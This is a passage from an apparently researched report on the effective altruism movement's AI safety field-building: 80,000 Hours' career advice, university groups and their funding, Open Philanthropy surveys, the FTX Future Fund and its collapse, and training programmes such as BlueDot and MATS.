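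A staff member replied that a separate website was still possible, but that the organisation had to decide how to use its existing staff and website. The site did not convey how urgent the organisation thought the problem was, and it wanted to be honest about its views. People who doubted the forecast could still use the career guide and the older articles on pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming. The staff member also pointed out that AI had been the top-ranked problem for years, so the change was smaller than it looked. Another commenter agreed that 80,000 Hours had largely narrowed its focus long before.

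Much of this reply is fair, but old articles go out of date, and a site that promotes one cause will attract fewer people who care about others. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours directed readers to Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, which advise on other causes, and said there was room for new projects. How much the movement lost therefore depends on how well those groups can reach the audience that 80,000 Hours gave up.

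80,000 Hours acknowledged that some people expected AGI later and that it was "taking a bet" that might fail. If AGI took several more decades, 80,000 Hours would have missed years of research on other careers, and some people might have given up long training to do work that seemed more urgent. Skills in AI safety would keep much of their value, so the loss would be mainly to other causes.

Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "AGI by 2030" in its announcement to "AGI within the next decade". It now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. This weakened the most urgent version of its argument, but someone who graduates now would still be early in their career in 2035.

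### Its work and advice in 2026

In July 2026 the job board narrowed further and stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. That year's models from Anthropic and OpenAI had shown faster progress than the board's manager expected, and the manager called the result an "all-hands-on-deck situation". The board kept junior jobs in those fields because they teach useful habits, such as careful reasoning about probabilities. 80,000 Hours says it hopes that some of the people who take these jobs will later use their skills on AI.

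The manager conceded that work in the other fields was much more tractable, but thought the urgency and importance of AI outweighed this. Since the 2025 change, about 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI, which shows that few current users would miss the other listings. It is weaker evidence of what users would otherwise have chosen, because 80,000 Hours had already begun to give AI jobs more prominence. The manager also said the decision could be wrong, and added more prominent links to boards that cover the other causes.

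80,000 Hours reached 50 staff in early 2026 and prepared a new edition of its career guide, with two added chapters on AI, for Penguin Random House to publish. It now also recommends AI risk work to people without technical training, in areas such as advocacy, communications, operations and field-building. In an interview about the book, Todd describes scenarios that range from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argues that not everyone should bet on the earliest date. A senior official can use their influence now, while a new graduate may do more good by building skills first. Todd is more cautious than the job board manager, who considers a plateau very unlikely.

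### How it judges jobs at AI companies

80,000 Hours sums up its advice on jobs at the leading AI companies as "it's complicated". In a review mostly dating from August 2024, it favours roles that directly reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety research, information security, some policy work and designing the rules for releasing new models. A researcher inside a company may have better models, more computing power and stronger colleagues than one outside. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks some of these jobs are among the most valuable anywhere, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall.

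80,000 Hours judges most other roles at an AI company by their main effect, which is to help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI sooner. These roles include marketing, fundraising and human resources, as well as research to make models more capable. It advises readers to avoid them unless they trust the company's leadership enough to want it to succeed. Some work is hard to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, and arguably sped up the whole field.

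80,000 Hours thinks some applicants make a weak argument when they say that taking a harmful job does no extra harm because someone else would take it. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, the successful applicant will probably do more harm than the runner-up. 80,000 Hours advises anyone who does join to keep friends and savings outside the company, watch for changes in their role and be ready to resign, because high pay and loyal colleagues can make it hard to leave. It also discloses that Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Effective altruists still disagree about whether people worried about AI should work at AI companies.

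## University groups and the people they recruited

80,000 Hours found that almost all of its most valuable career changes involved personal contact. Students often got that contact through a university group.

A new member usually starts with an introductory course. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020), which runs the movement's conferences and supports its groups, said that courses of about eight weeks were becoming a good way to recruit large numbers of people. Students do a few readings each week and discuss them in a small group. Organisers invite the most interested students to a retreat, and then to a conference where they can meet people who work in the field. After that, a student might apply for a summer fellowship, an internship or a job.

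Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, tells several such stories in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Adam Kaufman came to Harvard believing that superintelligent AI would be dangerous but nobody would build it in his lifetime. He joined the AI safety club's reading group, made most of his close friends there and became more worried as language models improved. At a retreat he talked to Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research. He went to Redwood through a training programme, took time off from his degree and has worked there since. Kaufman thinks he probably needed to be around clever people who were planning careers in AI safety before he would seriously consider one himself.

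Students can read the same arguments on a website, but in a university group they also make friends who take those arguments seriously. These friendships make the group more persuasive, and they also worry the group's critics.

### Paying the organisers

Volunteers ran many of the early groups. According to the Centre's *2020 Annual Review*, Stanford's effective altruism group had dedicated leaders with limited time before a grant paid for a full-time organiser. The Centre funded 20 groups in 2020, including new grants to groups at Harvard, Yale and MIT. It also assessed ten of its 2019 grants and counted three strong cases of impact, 19 moderate ones and 64 weak ones.

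Open Philanthropy then started a fellowship for organisers, with a wider scope than the Centre's programme. Bergal said when it opened that it would also support groups focused on longtermism, existential risk, AI safety, rationality or forecasting. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* lists about $7.6 million in grants from 2022 to 2025. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* reports more than $500 million in grants from the whole programme to get more people working on catastrophic risks, so the organisers received about 1.5% of the total.

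The size of individual payments drew more attention than the total. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the fellowship could pay an undergraduate organiser up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance and a yearly budget of up to $100,000 for the group. The Anchorage Daily News also ran the article, as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Open Philanthropy replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, that a student might get $80,000 for taking a year off to organise full time in an expensive city, but that most grants were much smaller. It gave one American group's budget as typical: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat. Even when the sums are modest, a student who is paid to organise a group has a financial reason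 to keep recruiting.

Open Philanthropy stopped accepting new applications for undergraduate stipends after 31 December 2024, whatever the group's subject. It still paid graduate students, and it referred effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism for funding. In July 2025 it handed its support for AI safety groups to Kairos, a smaller organisation. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes the replacement, which combines money with mentoring. Open Philanthropy said it still thought student groups were doing extremely valuable work, and that Kairos could give organisers more active help than Open Philanthropy had.

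### Separate groups for AI safety

Stanford students learned about AI safety through a class as well as a club. In 2018 Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, began working with the epidemiologist Steve Luby to develop a first-year course on preventing human extinction. Open Philanthropy later gave them more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which supports student research, holds an annual conference and sponsors a student group.

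Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student whose main concern was animal welfare, at first doubted that AI could wipe out humanity. He joined the university's effective altruism group, and the rapid progress of AI in 2022 made the warnings seem more plausible. That summer he announced a separate group, Stanford AI Alignment, which would recruit widely and then help the most promising students enter the field. The Anchorage Daily News article reports that he advertised its for-credit seminar without mentioning effective altruism or longtermism. About 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses by July 2023. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, Stanford students also started MATS, now a leading research training programme, as a part-time project.

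Harvard's AI safety club grew out of a weekly meeting where seven to ten students talked about existential risk in a dining hall. Gabriel Wu joined them after someone gave him *The Precipice*, Ord's book on the subject, when he started at the university. He later directed the club and now works on alignment at OpenAI. He says its members kept pushing him to apply for programmes and made sure he did not get lost.

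Early on, leaders of Stanford's effective altruism group invited Aric Floyd, who now presents videos for 80,000 Hours, to help build a community at MIT. The retreat where Kaufman met Shlegeris was for both the Harvard and MIT AI safety groups.

A separate group lets machine learning students study AI risk without first taking an interest in charity. AI safety groups appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe in the 18 months before the Post's article. Bergal writes that people who entered the field before 2023 were much more likely to have come through effective altruism, while newcomers often encounter AI safety directly.

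### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people who did longtermist work, or were interested in it, what had led them there. Eli Rose and Zabel, who ran the survey, asked well-connected people in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend respondents whose careers seemed especially valuable. As a rough test, the recommender should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being shut out of the field.

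For the *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 answered. Each received $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Of those who answered, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one.

The survey measured influence in four ways, which Open Philanthropy recommended weighing about equally:

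- Respondents named the four things in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do, without a list to choose from.
- Rose counted how many people mentioned each influence anywhere in their written answers to these open questions.
- Respondents rated 34 organisations, works and meeting places connected with the movement. "Slightly helped" earned one point, "helped" three and "helped a lot" ten, and the same degrees of hindrance cost one, three and ten points.
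- Respondents chose up to three influences that had helped them most, mainly from those 34.

Advisers also gave each respondent a weight, their guess at how much good that person's career would do. If someone with a weight of 20 said an organisation had "helped", the organisation earned three points in the unweighted count and 60 in the weighted one. Rose acknowledged that ranking people's careers this way "felt weird and risky".

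Among the 34 listed items, organisations got 60–70% of the credit, books and other writing got 20–30%, and groups and discussion sites got 10–20%. Rose also made a count that included conversations with particular people, using only the four main factors respondents had named. In that count, organisations got about 40%, individuals 30%, writing 15%, and groups and discussion sites 10%. In the points system, the best project scored only about 40 times as high as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total, although Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few projects would be over 100 times as influential as the rest.

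Open Philanthropy also divided the points that went to groups, of which respondents had mentioned 66:

| | Share of groups' unweighted points | Share of groups' weighted points |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at top-15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

Rose summarised these results as 65–75% of the credit for groups going to university groups, and 40–55% going to those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone. Groups and discussion sites together got at most 20% of the credit for the listed items, so the groups at those four universities got at most about 11%.

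Respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, and 9% had done so by 16. On average, they thought 16 would have been the best age for them to hear about it.

### What a sample of successes cannot show

Rose described the results as mainly "data about success stories". Suppose 200 students take an introductory course, five of them later work in AI safety, and ten leave with a low opinion of the whole subject. The advisers might recommend some of the five, but nobody would send the ten a questionnaire. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how many people a group puts off, and it cannot show how many of the five would have found the field anyway.

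About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, compared with 8% each at Oxford and Cambridge, which have nearly three times as many undergraduates. MIT therefore produced respondents at about twice the rate, yet Rose named it as a place where a group might achieve much more than it had. Many MIT students evidently entered the field without much help from a local group, which is some evidence that some of the people who credited the groups at Oxford or Stanford might have entered it without them.

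Open Philanthropy's method of finding respondents also favoured influences its advisers already knew. Some advisers worked for organisations on the list, and respondents knew that a major funder would see their names beside their answers. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose from a list that included it, but 13th or 15th when they had to name influences themselves. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's ranking. Local and student groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, on the open questions but fourth or seventh when people chose from a list, so prompting does not explain their high score.

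A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited. Some said organising had deepened their interest, but people who volunteer to run a group are probably already more committed than most. The oldest groups also had more time to produce successful members, which helps explain why four universities did so well.

Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023 with 329 people. When respondents named their four main influences without a list, university groups were the most common, appearing in 25% of answers, ahead of 80,000 Hours at 20% and the movement's conferences at 12%. 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded. The sample had much the same weaknesses as the earlier one, since organisations that recruit people into the field had suggested some of the respondents. The survey also mostly captured influences from 2020 to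 2022, before ChatGPT made AI risk a common topic of conversation.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, an open survey of the movement, gives some support to both results. In it, 25.6% of respondents named groups among the largest influences on their ability to do good, putting groups behind personal contacts, the 80,000 Hours website and GiveWell. The evidence that groups matter to people who stay is therefore fairly strong, but what would have happened without the groups remains unknown.

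### The movement's members and their priorities

The newest edition of the EA Survey, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents. Most were men and most were White, though less overwhelmingly so than in earlier years:

| | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 71.8% | 70.5% | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| White | 88.5% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Average age | 29.7 | 29.7 | 30.6 | 32.4 |

In a 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, about 30% of respondents who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Among respondents, 70% leaned left politically and 4.5% leaned right. The survey was voluntary, and less committed members were probably less likely to take it. It also covered the whole movement, so the members of an AI safety club could be quite different.

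Global poverty was clearly the highest-rated cause among effective altruists in 2015. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, found that AI risk was rated about as highly by 2024. AI was the top priority for 35% of respondents and global health and poverty for 30%, while about 70% put each at or near the top. Highly engaged members would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, which include catastrophic risks, compared with 29.7% among less engaged members.

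These averages could shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60 of 100 members put poverty first and 40 put AI first. If 20 who favour poverty leave and 20 newcomers who favour AI replace them, AI will lead 60 to 40. Rethink Priorities gave a similar warning about its own figures.

Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining effective altruism. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. Each of these shifts involved nearly a quarter of all respondents.

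But the choice of causes also affects who joins. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reports that in a 2023 supplement to the survey, 31.5% of respondents thought they probably would not have joined if the movement had supported different causes. People who left are also missing from later surveys. The number who answered the question about gender fell from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024. If supporters of global health were more likely to drop out, AI's average rating would have risen relative to global health's even if no one had changed their ratings. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the yearly averages do not show how much each contributed.

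### Criticism of elite recruitment

The Post's article described rich donors recruiting "an army of elite college students" to fight rogue AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave extra support to groups at 19 universities, which it chose mainly for their record of producing influential graduates such as Nobel laureates, politicians and major philanthropists. Recruiting there makes sense if a few people will have most of the influence over AI. But advisers who look for talent in their own circles will mostly find graduates of the same universities, so the survey results will make those universities look like the right places to recruit. In the 2020 survey, 44% of respondents had been undergraduates at a top-15 university, compared with about 15% in the wider movement's survey a year earlier.

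Several critics in the article thought the groups were too closed to outside ideas. Edwards said that online forums had replaced peer review, creating "a kind of alternate universe" without the academic world. Mukobi's original plan gives this some support. To protect the group's reputation, it proposed to concentrate on students and "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", which would make it harder for the group to find its own mistakes, because those professors were the most likely to disagree with it.

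Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, said the movement had "hijacked" the conversation. She and other researchers argued that the movement drew attention away from present harms, such as racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage. Open Philanthropy replied that these harms also deserve a strong response, and that they share a cause with the more extreme risks, which is that developers struggle to make AI systems behave as intended. It compared the two concerns to present and future damage from climate change, which few people regard as rivals. The comparison is fair for public policy, where the same rule can address both concerns, but it works less well for students, who each have only one career to devote to them.

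Open Philanthropy also said that under 5% of its AI spending over eight years had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. On the Post's total of nearly half a billion dollars, that is less than $25 million. This answers the charge of extravagance, but even a cheap programme can be open to the criticism that it recruits from too small a circle.

Mukobi told the Post that he understood why some people found the movement cultish. His group had stopped giving away Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after an old message by Bostrom, containing a racist claim about intelligence and a slur, came to light in January 2023. Bostrom apologised for the slur. Mukobi saw the message as Bostrom's failure, not the movement's.

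The criticism of early recruitment is harder to settle with surveys. Respondents wished they had heard about these ideas at 16, but this is limited evidence for outreach to schools because they are people for whom the ideas worked out. Someone who chose a degree because of a summer programme and later regretted it would not have been in the sample. 80,000 Hours concedes that recruiters can steer people into less useful work or put off capable students with a poor introduction. It thinks such harm is much rarer than the benefits, but admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey.

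Some of this has changed since 2023. Edwards told the Post that Stanford's computer science department would offer a regular class on alignment, taught by a postdoctoral fellow instead of students. 80,000 Hours says that safety research now appears regularly at major AI conferences, where outside experts review it. Open Philanthropy's organiser fellowship also went to people at universities beyond the usual ones, including Aalto in Finland and Ateneo de Manila in the Philippines.

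The membership of the wider movement has changed more slowly. People who joined recently are more likely to be women and less likely to be White than those who joined in its early years, but women's share of all survey respondents fell from 29.3% in 2022 to 26.3% in 2024. New members now first get involved at about 28 on average, compared with 25 in the earliest cohorts. Undergraduates fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024.

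Years of recruiting students have left AI safety with many early-career people and few experienced managers. 80,000 Hours reports that experienced staff sometimes have to manage others even when they would be more useful doing something else.

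## The FTX Future Fund in 2022

Until 2022, most large grants for AI safety and student groups came from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried launched a second large fund, the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed nine months later.

Bankman-Fried was the movement's most successful example of earning to give, which MacAskill had suggested to him when he was studying physics at MIT. He became a trader, started the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and opened the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. By early 2022 he was worth more than $20 billion on paper.

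The FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) promised at least $100 million that year for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In principle, the fund could spend up to $1 billion. Its areas included AI, catastrophic biological risks, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. Bankman-Fried's colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also contributed to the fund, and all three later pleaded guilty to fraud.

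Beckstead, who had managed Open Philanthropy's grants to the effective altruism community, ran the fund with MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. The fund gave the movement a second fortune to draw on, but people from the same small circle decided how to spend it.

### Where the money went

By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, divided them by area:

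| Area | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million | 26% |
| Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million | 23% |
| AI | 76 | $20 million | 15% |
| "Empowering exceptional people" | 18 | $10 million | 8% |
| Everything else | 77 | $38 million | 29% |

AI received the most grants from the fund but only the third-largest sum. That sum, $20 million in about four months, was still half of what the whole effective altruism movement spent on AI risk in a year around 2019. FTX's much larger investment in the AI company Anthropic was separate from the fund.

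The fund's staff chose 25 of the 262 grants, but these accounted for $73 million, more than half the money. They included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy to give away, about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10 million for a company developing a COVID-19 vaccine meant to work against all variants. By September the fund's total commitments had reached $210 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022).

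### Regranting, the open call and prizes

The fund wanted to find promising people and projects its staff would not otherwise hear about, so it gave other people budgets for recommending grants. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) describes the first 21 of these "regrantors". By April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Staff checked each recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually approved it within 72 hours and paid the recipient. By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants worth $31 million, including 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants.

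The fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants, and paid more if it later supported a project they had started. More than half the regrantors had made no grants by June, even though paying for volume could encourage careless spending. Staff estimated that about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make on their own judgment.

The regrantors' names were secret. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly defended this, arguing that applicants would otherwise flood regrantors with requests or flatter them. One commenter knew a former grantmaker who had quit partly because of the flattery, but conceded that secrecy risked nepotism. Regrantors could fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest, so a newcomer who didn't know a regrantor had to rely on the public call for applications.

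That call was open for three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications. The fund accepted 69. Staff had hoped to hear from technology founders who had read Ord's *The Precipice* but were not yet involved, but most of the good applications came from people already in effective altruism or working on these problems. A commenter pointed out that three weeks gave an outsider with a full-time job very little time to plan a new organisation. The result is therefore weak evidence that such founders did not exist, though it shows that the call mainly reached people already close to the movement.

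The fund also paid for prizes. It granted $50,000 for a contest to detect whether a neural network has hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, and $100,000 for prizes for the best criticism of effective altruism. In September it offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its views about AI, but FTX failed before the deadline for entries.

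The regranting trial was due to run until October, when staff planned a systematic review. They had partly randomised who received a budget and who could only recommend grants, and one reader suggested comparing the two groups' grants a few years later. FTX collapsed in November, and the field lost a rare chance to learn which method of grantmaking worked better.

### What sudden money did to careers

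Braden Leach was a law student at Berkeley with an offer from a law firm when a regrantor read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention. The regrantor recommended $175,000 for him to work on biosecurity at the Johns Hopkins center, and the fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down the firm. This is unusually good evidence that a grant changed what someone worked on, because he had another job offer and a close deadline, though the account comes from the fund itself.

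Most grants to individuals were smaller. The fund made more than 30 grants for training or a change of career, starting at $1,450. It made more than 20 others, of $3,000 to $20,000, for university students to spend a summer on research, mainly in AI safety. It also granted up to $490,000 for a nine-week course on machine learning and its safety for as many as 100 students, or about $4,900 a place. The 119 grants under $50,000 totaled about $2 million, so the fund reached many of its newcomers with less than 2% of its money.

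The fund made larger grants to start or expand organisations. Ought received $5 million for Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model, and the Swift Centre received $2 million to employ professional forecasters. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million to work on AI alignment with students and colleagues. His grant probably added more to AI safety research than a similar grant to an established group would have, because it brought in a senior academic from another field.

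The fund also paid more people to recruit others. Its grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism supported conferences, student groups and websites. It gave the Atlas Fellowship $5 million for scholarships and a summer programme for high school students, and Non-trivial Pursuits $1 million to help students plan careers. By June the fund had spent more on effective altruism itself than on AI, and its staff said they would like the community to propose less of this "meta" work. Recruiting is useful if there are jobs and mentors for the recruits, but in 2022 many of those jobs depended on the same donor who was paying the recruiters.

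The fund listed higher pay as one way it might attract professionals and academics from other work. Its grant lists do not show how much salaries rose across the field, because they combine pay with research costs and often omit the length of a grant. In a review of 2023, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some spending in the FTX era.

### Pandemic lobbying and the Flynn campaign

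Bankman-Fried also spent money on politics, separately from the Future Fund. His brother Gabe, a former congressional aide, ran Guarding Against Pandemics, which lobbied Congress for the $30 billion that the Biden administration had proposed in spring 2021 to prevent future outbreaks. That autumn the House passed a spending bill with much less for preparedness, and the bill died in the Senate. Congress never provided the $30 billion, but in December 2022 it created a White House office for pandemic policy.

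The largest bet was on Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy at the Future of Humanity Institute. He ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon and promised to prioritize pandemic prevention. Protect Our Future, a political committee which Bankman-Fried mostly funded, spent more than $10 million supporting him, about half as much as the Future Fund had given to AI by June. Many effective altruists also donated or volunteered. Flynn came second with about 18% of the vote, half the share of the winner, Andrea Salinas.

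The spending made Flynn well known, but it also made a cryptocurrency billionaire's motives a campaign issue. When a committee allied with House Democratic leaders added nearly $1 million for Flynn, his rivals jointly protested. Protect Our Future backed winners elsewhere, such as Lucy McBath in Georgia, but she was already a member of Congress and might well have won without its help. Flynn's loss in Oregon suggests that money could not make up for his weak local ties, though one primary cannot show whether a better-known candidate with the same backing would have won.

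### The collapse and the repayment claims

In early November 2022 a news report revealed that much of Alameda's wealth was in a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay because Alameda had been using the money. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

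The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before the bankruptcy. In an open letter, they said they were devastated that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of Reuters' reporting, some university researchers never received promised money, while others tried to return grants before a court could order them to. The Topos Institute announced in its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022) that it had declined FTX money.

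Grantees who had already been paid might have to return the money. Bankruptcy law can let a failed company's estate recover payments made before the failure, so that creditors can share them. These payments can include gifts to charities that knew nothing about a fraud. Some recipients had already spent the money or committed it in contracts.

The estate asked about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, according to Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade*. BERI, a charity that supports university research on existential risk, returned all its FTX money. The largest known repayment within the movement came from Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. It repaid $26,786,503, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to its *EV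 updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures then decided to make its projects legally independent of one another, partly because the crisis had shown the disadvantages of keeping so many in one legal entity.

A court-appointed examiner counted more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. The estate had recovered about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing them, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. The estate decided that the smallest donations were not worth pursuing, but some people with grants under $50,000 still received demand letters. For most American recipients, the threat of a lawsuit ended in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. One recipient commented that they gave their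 whole grant to global poverty charities after the threat ended.

### Open Philanthropy's higher bar

Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism in November 2022. It also invited applications from people in these fields who had lost Future Fund money. It had to become more selective because it had more projects to choose from and its assets had fallen with the stock market.

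Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explains how Open Philanthropy chose a new standard for grants. Staff ranked nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX-linked funders, and divided them into tiers. They then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year and still make its money last 20 to 50 years. With a 5% return after inflation, spending 8% of the starting sum each year would use it up in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% would make it last about 50.

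The top four tiers, which staff would now fund, contained about 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had given over those 18 months. Another 30% was in the fifth tier, which they would fund only under some conditions. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the earlier spending would have met the new standard. He described the exercise as "very messy" and said the other 45% had not gone to bad grants. Open Philanthropy did not publish the tiers, so an organisation planning its next year could not easily tell whether it met the new standard.

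### Morale and trust

In December 2022 Rethink Priorities added questions about the FTX crisis to its annual survey of the movement, and 1,312 people answered them. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* found that respondents' satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before the collapse. The crisis had given 58% of them concerns about the movement's central organisations but only 25% concerns about its principles, and 31% had substantially lost trust in its leaders. People who prioritised causes such as AI and pandemics were less troubled than those who favoured global poverty or mental health.

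A smaller survey a year later suggests that the damage lasted. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports average satisfaction of 6.77, down from 6.99 just after the collapse. Over the year, 39% of respondents had become less involved and 29% more involved. Another 31% still promoted the movement's ideas or projects but had stopped calling them "EA". By then, among people who explained their dissatisfaction, more gave the movement's choice of causes as a very important reason (22%) than gave the FTX collapse (13%). Both surveys probably understate the harm, because people who left in disgust were unlikely to fill them in.

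### Dependence on one donor, and a field that kept growing

These events may show that catastrophic risk work had become dangerously dependent on a single volatile fortune. Alternatively, the fund may have mattered less than it seemed, at least for AI, because research on AI risk continued to grow without it.

The amounts support the second reading. If AI kept its 15% share of the $210 million the fund had committed by September, it received about $32 million, roughly the size of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy estimated that the number of projects meeting its standard was growing by about 50% a year across all catastrophic risks. At that rate, growth would make up for a cut to 55% of the old level in only about 18 months, though Open Philanthropy saw early signs that growth was slowing.

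Todd (2024) spoke to more than 25 people in early 2024, mostly senior managers and researchers, and reported in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* that the number of people working on AI safety had increased greatly. Some had come from other causes, and some were drawn by the publicity around AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, so nobody can separate the effect of losing the fund from the effect of that publicity. The field grew after 2022 despite the loss, but it might have grown faster with the money.

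The recovery also depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, and this supports the first reading. Todd found that funding had become even more concentrated there. He thought $1 billion in an independent foundation might be worth several times as much as another $1 billion at Open Philanthropy. A commenter objected that this could be true only if Open Philanthropy was spending its money very badly. Todd replied that if the community had about $20 billion to give, a second opinion that improved its decisions by 10% would be worth $2 billion. Independent funders would also make the field more attractive to people who did not want their careers to depend on a few decision-makers. Another commenter doubted that $1 billion would change so much, since a new foundation would spend only part of it each year and Open Philanthropy might drop grants that the foundation would cover.

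Todd's figures are guesses, but the general argument is strong, because a project that Open Philanthropy rejected in 2023 had few other funders to apply to. The Future Fund had offered only a partly independent second opinion, since Beckstead brought much of his approach from Open Philanthropy. Its regrantors were more independent, but they stopped making grants when the fund's money was gone.

The loss of the fund set AI risk research back by a year or two at most, but it was much worse for people who had left jobs or started organisations because of its promises. The field's dependence on a few large funders has eased only partly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still accounts for more than half of what funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. One of the larger new donors, the OpenAI Foundation, holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares, so its giving depends on the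 value of a company whose risks the field is supposed to study.

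## Research training programmes and the community they formed

Students who became worried about AI through a university group, and programmers who followed 80,000 Hours' advice, usually could not yet do research on AI risk. Few universities taught the subject, and the organisations working on it had little time to train beginners. From 2021, training programmes began to fill this gap, funded largely by the same donors who had paid for the recruiting.

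### Courses, bootcamps and fellowships

Many people start with an online course from BlueDot Impact, which grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, and it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. Over 10,000 people have now taken its courses. BlueDot has raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants to people who want to change careers or start a project.

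BlueDot lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute among its alumni's employers. It has said that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the phrase. A quarter of the people it trained in 2024 would be 875, about four-fifths of the total number of people the best available count found in the field a year later. Either the 25% figure includes many jobs outside AI safety or it leaves out many of the people who took a course.

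Bootcamps teach technical skills more intensively. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) runs a five-week, full-time course in London for about 30 people at a time, with an optional extra week on the basics of neural networks. Participants learn the machine learning skills they need for experiments on large language models. ML4Good (2026) runs nine-day camps in Britain and France for about 20 people each, with separate versions for technical work and governance. It looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or a university group, so one person may pass through several programmes.

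The best-known research fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which began at Stanford. It pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher, usually for 10 to 12 weeks. By 2026 it had supported more than 500 people.

### An applicant's path through MATS

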